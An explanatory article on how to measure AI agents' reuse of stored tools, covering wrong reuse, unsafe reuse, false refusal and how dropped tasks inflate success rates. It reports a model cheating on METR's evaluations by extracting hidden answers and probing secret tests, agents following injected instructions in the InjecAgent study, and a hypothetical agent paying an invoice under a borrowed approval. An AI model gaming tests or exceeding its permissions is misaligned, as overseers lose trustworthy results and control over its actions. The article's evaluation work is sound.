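# Measuring tool reuse by AI agents: useful success, wrong and unsafe reuse, false refusal, and cost

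## What tool reuse is and what a success rate hides

Tool reuse means that an AI agent keeps something that worked on one task (a function, a script, or a written procedure) and uses it again on a later one. This spares the agent from working out the same steps every time. It also carries a risk, because the agent inherits the tool's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down, just as programmers do when they reuse shared code. Evaluations of agents usually report a success rate, the share of tasks whose results pass a check. This rate doesn't distinguish between tasks where a stored tool helped, tasks where it did damage, and tasks where the agent ignored a suitable tool and worked out the steps again.

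An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding what to do, acting and adjusting to the result. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides an agent built on a large language model into the model and a harness, the surrounding software that feeds the model its observations, carries out its actions, keeps its files and checks results. Stored tools are part of the harness, so an agent can gain tools without any change to its model.

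A tool, in the broad sense, is anything an agent can call or follow to do part of a task, such as a payment service or a page of instructions. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to need it. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a skill can be a function, a plain-language instruction, a folder of files or a workflow graph. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves "tool" for a single fixed operation, such as a web search, and defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other programs can call it. The broad sense of "tool" is more useful for counting mistakes, because an agent can misapply a one-line function just as easily as a ten-page procedure.

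An agent's library is the set of stored tools it can use. The test for reuse is whether the agent used a tool that was already in the library before the task began. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) apply the same test in EvolveTool-Bench, their benchmark in *Beyond Task Completion*. Among language-model agents, tool reuse goes back to three systems from 2023: Voyager, which built up code skills while playing Minecraft; LATM ("LLMs as Tool Makers"), in which agents write tools for other agents to call; and CREATOR, which separates making a tool from using it.

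### One tool, from making to use

An agent in a hypothetical accounts office enters and pays supplier invoices. The first invoices come from British suppliers, who put the day before the month in dates. The agent writes a short function that turns 03/04/2026 into 3 April 2026, tries it on a few invoices and keeps it.

To store the function, the agent gives it a name and a description. A common package is a folder built around a main file called SKILL.md. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) says the folder contains metadata for finding the skill, instructions, resources such as templates, and optionally scripts and extra documentation. When the next invoice arrives, the harness or the agent searches the library for matching descriptions. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes the usual way of loading a skill, in which the agent first sees only the short metadata and the full file enters its context (the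 text available to the model) once the skill looks relevant. Then the agent runs the function and enters the date.

The gate is the check on whether the stored tool suits the invoice at hand. It can be a similarity threshold, a separate model or the agent's own judgement. If the gate rejects the tool, the agent's fallback is to do the task from scratch, hand it to a person or give up.

A gate can only be as good as the information it works from. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) includes applicability conditions in its formal definition of a skill, but skills often come without them. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills from 7,776 GitHub repositories and found that 28.9% had no statement of when to use them. Only 35.2% included steps for verifying a result, and 49.6% explained what to do after a failure. Only 14.6% contained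 scripts, so most of these skills rely on prose that a model has to interpret. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on about 88% of text blocks. The sample includes only skills with more than three recorded commits, and skills that people wrote once and forgot are probably worse.

The office's date reader is a typical case. Its description, "reads invoice dates", omits the day-month order, so an agent looking for a tool to read an American invoice will find it too.

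### Five levels of use

"The agent used the tool" can mean several things. Zhang's September 2026 review, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, distinguishes five levels at which an evaluation can measure use.

| Level | What the evaluation records | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which tools the agent can see or call | The date reader's description appears in the agent's menu |
| Retrieval | Which tools the search ranks highly for this task | The date reader comes first for "enter this invoice" |
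| Activation | Whether the agent loads or runs the tool | The agent calls the function |
| Use | Whether the agent follows the tool's output or procedure, and how | The agent enters the date that came back |
| Outcome | Success, along with cost, delay and risk | The ledger holds the right date, at some price in time |

The order is typical but not universal. In a long task the sequence can recur at every step, and each decision changes the situation for later ones. Zhang also points out that the middle levels can be skipped, because skill names and descriptions in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. The library may therefore have affected a task even when no tool call was recorded.

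The usage rate depends on the level at which use is counted. An agent may search the library on most tasks, get nothing back on many of them, load a tool on fewer still, and then ignore what it loaded. Counting each of these events gives a different usage rate and a different group of tasks for computing success.

A robot-control study from October 2026 shows how much the levels can differ and why the matter has become urgent. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems 18 tasks for a two-armed robot, including stacking blocks, inserting a key and pouring liquid into a cup. After a first attempt, each system had up to 17 further rounds per task. Between rounds it could revise a persistent workspace of code, tools and notes, but its model's weights stayed fixed. In later rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 generated over 96% of their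 actions with tools they had written themselves, and GPT-6 Sol generated 67% that way. By contrast, the models in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 99% of the actions directly.

Astra solved 15 of the 18 tasks, Opus 13, GPT-6.1 Sol 12, Sonnet 11, GPT-6 Sol 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1. In the top four, systems that hardly use their own tools alternate with systems that do almost everything through them, so the scores don't show how much a system relies on its tools. The difference matters a lot to anyone who has to maintain or audit such a system, because if nearly every action passes through self-written code, a hidden assumption in that code can spoil many actions at once.

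The 96% is a share of actions, and the rounds repeat the same task, so it measures reliance on self-written tools and is weak evidence of reuse on new tasks. Li and colleagues also traced tools across rounds, counting a tool and the later versions derived from it as one line. Of the lines that had a later round to be used in, 35% of Opus's were used again, against 17% for Sonnet and 9% for GPT-6 Sol. Reuse was also concentrated, with the most-used tenth of reused lines accounting for 48% of later calls for Opus, 76% for Sonnet and 83% for GPT-6 Sol.

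The study has only three cases of transfer to a different task, each run once, but the results are encouraging. For example, Sonnet had earlier needed nine rounds to succeed at covering blocks, but it succeeded in round 1 when given a workspace pooled from the other tasks.

### Three failures behind one number

In the accounts office example, an American supplier sends an invoice dated 03/04/2026, meaning March 4, and the date reader returns 3 April. This is wrong reuse, meaning that the tool does not fit the task and so gives a wrong result. Whether anyone notices depends on the date. A 365-day year has 221 dates with a day above 12, and on those the function reads the day as a month that does not exist and can stop with a visible error. On 12 dates, such as 5 May, both orders give the same date, so the result is correct. The function turns the other 132 into valid, plausible but wrong dates.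 A checker (the test, program or person that decides whether a result is right) will pass all 132 if it checks only that the field holds a real date.

Reuse is unsafe when it breaks a permission or causes harm, even if the result passes a check. Suppose an agent has a payment tool that requires an approval reference. A manager approved invoice A last week, and the agent now uses that approval to pay invoice B. The supplier and amount are both correct, so a checker that compares the payment with invoice B finds no error, but nobody approved the payment.

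Then a British invoice arrives in an unfamiliar layout. The date reader would handle it correctly and the agent has permission to run the tool, but the gate blocks it. The agent works out the date from scratch and gets it right, but this takes more computation and time. This is a false refusal. In a task refusal, the agent would decline the whole invoice. The success rate counts a false refusal followed by a correct answer the same as any other success.

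Suppose the office now loosens the gate so that the agent reuses stored tools more readily. False refusals fall, and some invoices that used to run out of time while the agent worked from scratch now succeed. But the date reader also runs on more American invoices and misreads some of them. If the checker catches these new misreadings and they equal the rescued invoices in number, the success rate stays the same. Payments under borrowed approvals also rise, but they pass the checker and so don't change the rate. A manager who watches only the success rate would conclude that the new gate made no difference, even though all three failures have changed, two of them for the worse.

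Useful success, a stricter measure, counts a task only if the agent did it correctly, within its permissions, and without a person taking over. This excludes the borrowed approvals. It still does not distinguish a wrong date caused by a stored tool from one the agent produced by itself, and it does not record a false refusal if the task ended well. Errors caused by stored tools and false refusals therefore need separate counts.

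### Why cached answers count as evidence

Research on semantic caches, a neighbouring field, has measured the choice between reusing and redoing in some detail. A semantic cache stores answers that a language model has already given. When a new question resembles an old one closely enough, the cache returns the stored answer and saves a call to the model. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) explain in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that similarly worded questions can need different answers, so any returned answer might be wrong. *MemBoost* (2026) calls the two possible errors false hits and false misses. A false hit, which corresponds to wrong reuse, returns a stored answer that does not suit the question. A false miss, which corresponds to false refusal, fails to return a suitable stored answer, so the saving is lost.

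*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats skill libraries, agent memories and answer caches as a single phenomenon. Each compresses a chain of reasoning into one step and can keep giving the old result after the facts behind it have changed.

Experiments on caches show that reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, altered numbers in source documents after a cache had stored answers based on them. A cache that tested only for similar wording answered 62% of all queries from its store, and 35% of all queries received a wrong stored answer. Shah's stricter version, which also checks the current evidence, returned no wrong stored answers in that test, but it answered only about one in 200 queries from its store.

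That caution is sensible when documents have changed, but it has a bigger downside when they haven't. On questions repeated word for word, the plain cache returned a correct stored answer for roughly a quarter of all queries and a wrong one for about 15%. The strict cache used stored answers for only 4%, so it rejected most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Cui and colleagues found a similar waste in vCache, a system that learns a separate rule for each stored answer and lets the operator cap the share of queries answered wrongly. On three streams of queries, vCache's error rate was only 12% to 55% of the allowed maximum. vCache does not return a stored answer until it has at least four verdicts on whether that answer is correct, and 33% to 64% of its decisions involved answers with fewer than four. Many of its refusals were therefore due to a lack of evidence, a problem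 that any tool an agent has just written also has.

A problem similar to the borrowed approval also occurs in caches. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Query Similarity* that a change in authorization can make a stored response unsafe to reuse, even when the new request reads almost the same as the old one. Their system chooses whether to reuse the response, verify it first or generate a new one.

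The analogy between caches and tools breaks down when a tool can act. A stored answer is text and does harm only if a person or program acts on it, but a payment tool moves the money itself. Redoing the task does not recover the money and may pay the supplier twice. Declined reuse is also harder to check for such tools. When a cache declines a stored answer, the model's fresh answer shows whether the stored one would have been right, so Cui and colleagues can check every miss without an extra run. A declined payment can be tried only in a test copy of the system. A tool also computes a new result from each input, whereas a stored answer stays fixed, so one sound date reader can serve thousands of invoices with different dates. The cache studies are therefore good evidence on how gates err and how to count the errors, but their percentages do not transfer to tools.

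## How to count every task

The complete denominator for measuring failures in tool reuse is the number of tasks assigned to the agent, including those that crashed, timed out, went to a person or could not be scored. Leaving some out changes every rate computed from the rest. The missing tasks are often harder than average, which makes the agent look better than it is.

### A ledger of 1,000 invoices

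Suppose the accounts office gives its agent 1,000 invoices, each with one stored tool the agent might use. If there were several candidate tools, the office would label each pairing of invoice and tool. Before the run, two clerks label every invoice. On 600, the tool fits and the agent is allowed to use it. On 300, the tool does not fit, as with the date reader on an American invoice. On the other 100, the agent has no permission to use the tool, for example because no manager has approved the payment. The clerks check permission first, so these 100 get the label "forbidden" whether or not the tool would have worked.

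The clerks need to know what the tool actually does, because if they rely on its description, "reads invoice dates", they will make the same mistake as the agent. They should also judge whether the tool fits each invoice before anyone sees the results, because a clerk who knows that an invoice came out wrong may be quicker to say it didn't.

The agent then decides, invoice by invoice, whether to reuse the tool.

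| Label before the run | Tasks | Reused | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fits and is permitted | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Tool does not fit | 300 | 45 | 255 |
| Tool is forbidden | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 530 | 470 |

Every invoice ends in exactly one of four ways.

| What the agent did | Useful success | Unsafe | Handed to a person | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused a fitting tool | 456 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 480 |
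| Reused a tool that did not fit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Reused a forbidden tool | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Declined the tool | 329 | 0 | 80 | 61 | 470 |
| All | 785 | 5 | 80 | 130 | 1,000 |

The 24 failures in which the agent used a tool that suited the invoice don't count as wrong reuse, because something else went wrong, such as the agent typing a correct date into the wrong field. Of the 61 failures after the agent declined a tool, 20 were crashes or timeouts, and in the other 41 the agent did the task from scratch and got it wrong.

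The useful success rate is the number of useful successes divided by the number of tasks assigned. Here, there were 456 + 329 = 785 useful successes in 1,000 tasks, or 78.5%.

A less careful team could get a much higher figure from the same run. Its checker passes the five unapproved payments, so the team counts 790 successes. It treats the 80 invoices that went to a person as unfinished and the 20 crashes and timeouts as technical faults, and leaves out all 100. The result is 790 out of 900, or 87.8%.

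Most of that 9.3-point gap comes from the smaller denominator. Counting the five payments as successes raises the rate only from 78.5% to 79.0%, and dropping 100 invoices then raises it to 87.8%. This way of counting also rewards an agent for handing over invoices. If the agent had handed over the 41 invoices that it got wrong by fresh work, the team would have reported 790 out of 859, or 92.0%, although the agent had completed no more invoices.

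### Three denominators for each error

An error rate depends on what you divide the error count by. The same 45 wrong reuses can be 8.5% of decisions to reuse a tool, 15% of tasks where wrong reuse was possible, or 4.5% of all assigned tasks.

| Error | Per decision | Per task with the relevant label | Per task assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reuse | 45 of 530 reuses = 8.5% | 45 of 300 tasks where the tool does not fit = 15% | 45 of 1,000 = 4.5% |
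| Unsafe reuse | 5 of 530 reuses = 0.9% | 5 of 100 tasks where the tool is forbidden = 5% | 5 of 1,000 = 0.5% |
| False refusal | 120 of 470 declined tools = 25.5% | 120 of 600 tasks where the tool fits and is permitted = 20% | 120 of 1,000 = 12% |

The rate per decision matters to someone reviewing the agent's work. A clerk who knows only that the agent used a stored tool on an invoice should expect a wrong reuse about one time in twelve. But this rate depends on how often the agent uses tools that fit. Suppose a new gate lets it reuse the tool on 580 of the fitting invoices instead of 480, while wrong reuses stay at 45. The wrong-reuse rate per decision falls from 8.5% to 7.1%, even though the new gate is no better at spotting a tool that does not fit.

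To judge the gate, the office needs the rate per task with the relevant label. That rate is also the most likely to carry over to another office. A branch might have 600 invoices that the tool does not fit, 300 that it fits, and 100 where it is forbidden. If the gate makes mistakes there at the same rate for each label, wrong reuse stays at 15% of the tasks where the tool does not fit. But it doubles to 9% of all tasks and more than triples to 26.9% of reuses. A published rate per decision is therefore hard to apply elsewhere without the mix of tasks.

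The rate per task assigned measures the damage to the whole workload, so it is the one to use for staffing and cost. It can mislead about safety, because a test with no forbidden tools will show an unsafe-reuse rate of zero even if the agent would have reused a forbidden tool had there been one.

A single reuse can be both wrong and unsafe, as when a stored tool matches an invoice to the wrong supplier and the agent pays that company. The reuse is wrong because the tool did not fit the task, and unsafe because the payment did harm. The evaluator should count such a case in both error rates but only once in the ledger, under "unsafe", and should report how many cases are both. If this had happened in 3 of the 45 wrong reuses, the office would have 45 wrong reuses and 8 unsafe ones, but 50 affected invoices rather than 53. The unsafe rate would rise to 8 of 530 reuses and 8 of 1,000 tasks.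 It would stay at 5 of 100 on forbidden tasks, because the three extra cases were not labeled forbidden.

### How tasks drop out of published results

Researchers sometimes remove tasks before the run because they look impossible. ToolBench is a benchmark of 1,100 requests that agents answer by calling online services, many of which later stopped working. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried the services again for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. ToolBench used a language model to judge whether each task was solvable and, oddly, counted the tasks it judged unsolvable as passes.

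This rule badly distorted the scores. Guo and colleagues tested one model on the same 200 tasks with two prompting methods. In the first run of each, the judge marked 19 tasks as solved by the plain step-by-step method and 17 by a method that searches through alternative steps. Yet the pass rates were 33.0% and 50.5%, respectively. The judge had marked 23 tasks as unsolvable in one run and 68 in the other, although the tasks were identical.

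To fix this, the team had three language models judge once, in advance, whether each task could be solved, and kept 765 of the 1,100 tasks. They kept 163 of 200 tasks in one group but only 106 of 200 in another. Because the list is fixed, an agent can no longer gain from a verdict of "unsolvable". One weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo helped choose the tasks, graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested.

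Later work still relies on the smaller set. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) uses the pass rate on solvable tasks, and *ParaTool* (2026) lists 158 questions for a group that originally had 200. The smaller set is sensible for comparing how well models call tools. It is less useful for predicting how well an agent would work in an office, because real users do send requests that no available tool can answer, and a good agent has to recognize them.

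Tasks can also drop out of the count because the agent never produced a tool for them. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent of the same name that writes its own skills. They used 75 of the 94 practical tasks in SkillsBench, the ones that all four agents in their comparison could run locally, and they acknowledge that the other 19 may be harder. MUSE-Autoskill made a usable skill for 47 of the 75 tasks and scored 85.24% on those 47. Lin and colleagues gave the remaining 28 a score of zero, which lowered the score over all 75 to 53.42%.

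Lin and colleagues were right to keep the 28 tasks, because the other 47 were much easier. Without skills, the agent scored 74.92% on the 47 and 46.95% on all 75, which implies that it scored almost nothing on the 28. With skills, it scored 85% on the 47, a gain of about 10 points on those tasks and 6.5 points over all 75. Comparing that 85% with the 46.95% on all 75 would make the gain look like 38 points. The actual gains are weak evidence of how well skills would work on new tasks, since Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from.

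Nobody knows how the agent would have done on the 19 tasks left out at the start. Its score over all 94 tasks would be between 42.6%, if it had failed all 19, and 62.8%, if it had solved them all.

A third way to lose tasks is to discard outputs that are hard to classify. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text returned by a tool, such as a product review, contains an attacker's instructions. It measured how often the agents carried out those instructions. The main rate excludes outputs that broke the required format, repeated the previous tool call or had no real content, because these could not be classed as either a successful or a failed attack. An appendix gives the rate over all cases.

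| Model | Valid outputs, no attack | Valid outputs under attack | Attack success, valid outputs only | Attack success, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 100.0% | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama2-70B | 82.4% | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |

The choice of denominator reverses the ranking of Llama2-13B and GPT-4. Llama2-13B looks twice as vulnerable among valid outputs, but GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions about 26 times as often over all cases. The 50% rate for Llama2-13B comes from only about 18 outputs, so Zhan and colleagues left it out of their main results.

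A low rate over all cases is not proof of safety either, because an agent that produces unusable output is useless to its owner. But the two columns of valid outputs point to a more serious problem with the exclusion. Llama2-13B gave valid outputs in every case without an attack, and in almost none with one. The attack seems to have caused the invalid outputs, so leaving them out removes part of what the test was meant to measure. (The rates themselves are out of date. *CommandSans* (2025) puts attack success against the newer GPT-4o at 8.6% in the basic version of this test.)

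The last case is success achieved by breaking the rules. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

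METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

Discarding left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

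A measure of useful success should count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not done the task by permitted means. The five unapproved payments in the invoice ledger should count as failures for the same reason. This choice changes the office's success rate by half a percentage point, but it changes METR's estimate by a factor of more than 20.

### Deciding in advance what counts

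Drug trials have the same difficulty. Patients stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die, and the result depends on how the researchers count these cases. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1), 2019), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Researchers must define what they are trying to estimate before the trial, including how each kind of event will count.

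Zhang applies this framework to agent evaluations, where intercurrent events include loading a skill but ignoring it, running out of steps or tokens, and infrastructure failures.

The addendum describes several strategies for such events, and the choice affects how to count the 80 invoices that went to a person. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a handover counts as a failure of the agent, which gives the 78.5%. A treatment-policy strategy counts only the final result, whether or not the event took place. If the clerks get all 80 invoices right, the office ends up with 865 correct and permitted invoices, or 86.5%. A hypothetical strategy counts what the agent would have done with no one available to take over. The ledger doesn't record that, so this strategy needs a further run or a guess.

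Each of these figures can be useful. An owner deciding whether to run the whole system, clerks included, may care most about the 86.5%. Someone comparing two agents needs the 78.5%, because the 86.5% credits the agent with the clerks' work. Choosing a counting rule after the results are in is risky, because people may pick whichever rule gives the best number.

ICH also warns against comparing groups that formed during the trial. Patients who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so comparing the two groups mixes the drug's effect with differences between the patients. Agent evaluations can have the same problem. If one gate finishes 900 invoices and another finishes 800, comparing their success rates on finished invoices means comparing two different sets of invoices, because the second gate may have given up on the hard ones.

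It also helps to distinguish intercurrent events from missing data. After a patient dies there is no later blood pressure to measure, and ICH says that researchers should not generally treat such a value as missing. Similarly, if the agent crashes on an invoice, the office knows that the invoice was not entered and can count this as a failure. But if the agent entered the invoice and the office has since lost the original, nobody can tell whether the entry is right. This result is missing data and needs separate treatment.

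Trial reports must also state how often each event happened in each group, and when, according to a summary in ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*. Researchers who change what they are estimating must amend the trial's protocol, which leaves a record of the change. An evaluator of agents could follow both practices with little effort by writing down the counting rules before the run, dating any later change, and publishing each system's handovers, crashes and timeouts next to its success rate.

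### Bounds for tasks nobody could score

When some scores are missing, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of useful success. If *k* of the *n* assigned tasks are known useful successes and *u* are unscored, the lowest rate is *k*/*n*, where every unscored task failed, and the highest is (*k* + *u*)/*n*, where every one succeeded.

Suppose the office loses the originals of 50 of the 785 invoices that the agent handled correctly. It can now confirm 735 successes and cannot score 50 invoices, so the success rate lies between 73.5% and 78.5%. Dropping the 50 would give 735 out of 950, or 77.4%, but this assumes, without support from the data, that the agent did as well on the lost invoices as on the others. The originals may have gone missing because they were bad scans, which are also harder to read.

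The width of the range equals the share of unscored tasks, here five percentage points. If a rival system has a rate of 76% with every task scored, the office cannot yet tell which system is better. It can narrow the range by asking suppliers for new copies. If 30 arrive and all 30 entries prove correct, the range shrinks to between 76.5% and 78.5%, and the office's own agent is ahead on these invoices.

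Bounds also work for the error rates, although the denominator may change too. Suppose the clerks cannot agree whether the tool fits 30 of the 300 invoices in the "does not fit" group, and the agent reused the tool on 6 of these with a wrong result. That leaves 39 wrong reuses on 270 undisputed invoices. The rate is lowest if the tool did fit the 6 invoices but not the other 24, which gives 39 out of 294, or 13.3%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 45 out of 276, or 16.3%. The disagreement matters little here, but it could matter a great deal for unsafe reuse, where a dispute over two or three invoices would change the count by half.

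### When an exclusion is legitimate

The office can remove tasks that provide no information about the agent, such as a blank scan or a second copy of an invoice already in the set, before the run. An exclusion is legitimate if the agent's behaviour could not have affected which tasks were removed, and if the same tasks are removed for every system in the comparison. The evaluator also has to publish how many tasks were removed and why, and limit any claim to the tasks that remain.

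By this standard, the 765 solvable tasks in StableToolBench are acceptable for comparing models. So are the 75 tasks that Lin and colleagues ran, provided that nobody presents the result as a score on all 94. InjecAgent's main rate does not meet the standard, because the model's own output determines whether a case counts, but InjecAgent also reports the other rate, so readers can correct for this. Discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated does not meet the standard either. Leaving out handovers also fails, because the agent decides when to hand over.

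Crashes are harder to classify because they aren't always the agent's fault. If a power cut stops the test computer, the evaluator should rerun every invoice that was open at the time, including any that still came out right. If the computer runs out of memory because the agent tried to load the whole invoice archive at once, that counts as a failure. The cause is often unclear from the logs. The office can then count the crash as a failure in the main rate and, as a check, calculate the rate without it. In the ledger, removing all 20 crashes and timeouts would raise useful success from 78.5% to 80.1%.

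## Wrong reuse

Wrong reuse has four main causes, and each needs a different fix. The tool may have been wrong from the start, like an invoice function that adds tax to totals that already include it. It may work only within limits that nobody recorded, like a date reader that assumes British day-month order. The gate may pick the wrong tool, such as a credit-note reader for an ordinary invoice, even though the library holds a suitable one. Or the tool may have become outdated since the agent stored it, like a function that still applies the old tax rate after a government raises it.

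### Tools that were wrong from the start

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy built EvolveTool-Bench to evaluate the tool library an agent builds as well as its answers. Each session is a fixed series of 11 tasks that share one library, which starts with a few supplied tools and resets before the next session. Every task has a role, so evaluators can trace a failure to making, reusing or combining tools.

| Role | Tasks per session | What the task requires | Tasks with a verifier, over eight sessions |
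|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Using the supplied tools | Not graded |
| Gap | 2 | A capability the library lacks | 15 of 16 |
| Variant | 2 | A capability from an earlier task | 15 of 16 |
| Compose | 1 | Several capabilities in a chain | 4 of 8 |
| Regress | 1 | An earlier capability, after the library has changed | 8 of 8 |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handling malformed or unusual input | 9 of 16 |

The benchmark has nine sessions: five on unfamiliar data formats, three on numerical problems and one on calling a web service. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy left the web-service session out of their main results because its verifiers were unfinished. The other eight sessions contain 64 tasks meant for grading, and 51 of these have a verifier that gives a definite pass or fail. Leaving out the other 13 is fair to the systems compared, because it doesn't depend on what any agent did. But 11 of the 13 are compose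 or adversarial tasks, so the results provide the least evidence about chained tools and odd inputs.

Claude Haiku 4.5 ran every session three times under each of five protocols. Three of the protocols are simplified imitations of published systems, so their scores don't measure how well the originals perform. In the benchmark, a reuse, including a call to a supplied tool, counts as "correct" if the task passed and "incorrect" if it failed.

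| Protocol | What happens to tools | Completion | Tools created | Correct reuses | Incorrect reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | The agent writes a tool once and stores it untested | 0.358 | 114 | 18 | 36 |
| No-Evolution | The agent has only the supplied tools | 0.337 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| EvoSkill-style | The agent stores written hints, not code | 0.332 | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| ToolMaker-style | The agent diagnoses and rewrites its tools | 0.292 | 18 | 9 | 15 |
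| CREATOR-style | The agent decides whether to make a tool before doing the task | 0.287 | 111 | 12 | 24 |

Completion, the share of verified tasks that passed, differs by 7.1 points between the top and bottom protocols. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 13 points, so the scores don't show which protocol is better. The libraries differ far more in size than the protocols do in completion. One-Shot and CREATOR-style each stored over 100 tools, which an owner would have to maintain for no measurable gain.

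### Why a failed task does not prove wrong reuse

Across the five protocols, 120 of 177 reuses (68%) were "incorrect", but it is unlikely that two thirds of reuses went to tools that did not fit. In the No-Evolution row, the agent made no tools of its own, yet 18 of its 27 reuses (67%) were in failed tasks. It also failed about 66% of all its verified tasks, so tasks with reuse failed about as often as tasks overall, as would be expected if most of the tasks were too hard for the model.

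The same rule would mislead the accounts office. Of its 530 reuses, 69 ended in a failed invoice, but the tool was suitable in 24 of those cases. The rule would also count the five unapproved payments as correct reuses.

A task can also pass when the agent reuses a tool that doesn't fit. The date reader doesn't fit an American invoice dated 5 May, but it returns the right date by luck because the day and month are the same number. An agent may also notice a bad output and correct it. In either case, the pass rate doesn't show that the gate's choice was wrong. Only a label for fit, made before the run, can identify these cases.

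The counts also overstate how many separate reuse decisions the model made. It made nearly the same decisions in each of the three runs, so all the counts are multiples of three, and One-Shot's 54 reuses amount to about 18 separate decisions.

### Replaying stored tools on hidden inputs

A more direct way to find bad tools is to test the tools themselves. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reran the three tool-making protocols, this time keeping the source code of every tool. Completion in these runs was between 0.31 and 0.34. They then tested each tool's intended capability on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen, about half of them ordinary and half adversarial.

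Of 222 stored tools, 215 (96.8%) scored zero for correctness. That includes all 119 from One-Shot, all 19 from the ToolMaker-style protocol and 77 of the 84 from the CREATOR-style one. Hand-written reference programs scored 1.00 on all 16 test suites, so the tests were passable. (Writing the references also exposed two test entries that no program could have passed. Repairing these did not change any agent-written tool's score.)

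Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the zeros to overfitting, in which the agent fitted each tool so closely to the example it was working on that the tool could pass that task and fail all others. The date reader is a mild case, since the agent tried it only on British invoices. If they are right, passing the original task is almost no evidence that a tool is fit to store.

However, mismatched interfaces could have caused the zeros. A tool may do the right computation but expect its input, or return its output, in a different form from the one in the test. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't test for this. Their perfect reference scores don't rule it out, because whoever wrote the references could see what form the tests required.

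A second experiment, with a Claude Sonnet model, gives weak evidence of wrong reuse. One stored function computes CRC32, a standard checksum with one right answer for every input. It ran without crashing on every adversarial input but scored zero for correctness. Its code returns −1 whenever the input is not raw bytes, so a test that supplied text would produce this pattern.

Some tools may also have been helpers. A checksum function can work correctly and still fail a test of a whole file decoder. Helpers may be common, because One-Shot stored about five tools per session, although only two tasks per session are designed to need a new capability.

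Another Sonnet result is hard to explain by overfitting alone. A decoder scored zero on its hidden inputs in a session where the agent completed 95% of its verified tasks. The agent may have done most of that work without the decoder, which it reused only twice according to the log, or the replay may have called the decoder differently than the agent did.

Seven tools scored above zero, and one capability, checking records against a schema, reached 1.00 in all three runs, so an agent could meet the required interface at least sometimes. A mismatch with that interface is a defect if other programs call the tool in a fixed way, but an agent that reads the code first can convert the input and get a correct answer. Rerunning the 215 tools with their inputs and outputs converted to the right form would show how many still give wrong answers.

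### A call that runs is not a right result

Some studies instead report call success, the share of tool calls that finish without an error. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared this rate for reused tools and fresh commands. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 office tasks in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany) and 480 in banking, consulting and law (APEX-Agents). In one of five set-ups, the agent could run any shell command and save its own tools in a folder that persisted across tasks.

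| Benchmark and model | Tools created | Used on a later task | Call success, agent's own tools | Call success, fresh commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 80.1% | 86.2% |

Storing a tool did not make calls more reliable. Failure rates were about equal for Opus, and GPT-5.5's stored tools failed 5 to 6 percentage points more often. The comparison is rough because the definition covers any call to a tool the agent wrote, apparently including calls on the task it wrote the tool for. The agent may also use stored tools for different kinds of steps.

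These rates are a poor measure of wrong reuse, because a call can succeed and still return the wrong answer. The date reader's call succeeds even when it misreads March 4 as 3 April. Its call on 03/25/2026 fails, but this is safer because the agent can see the error and read the date another way.

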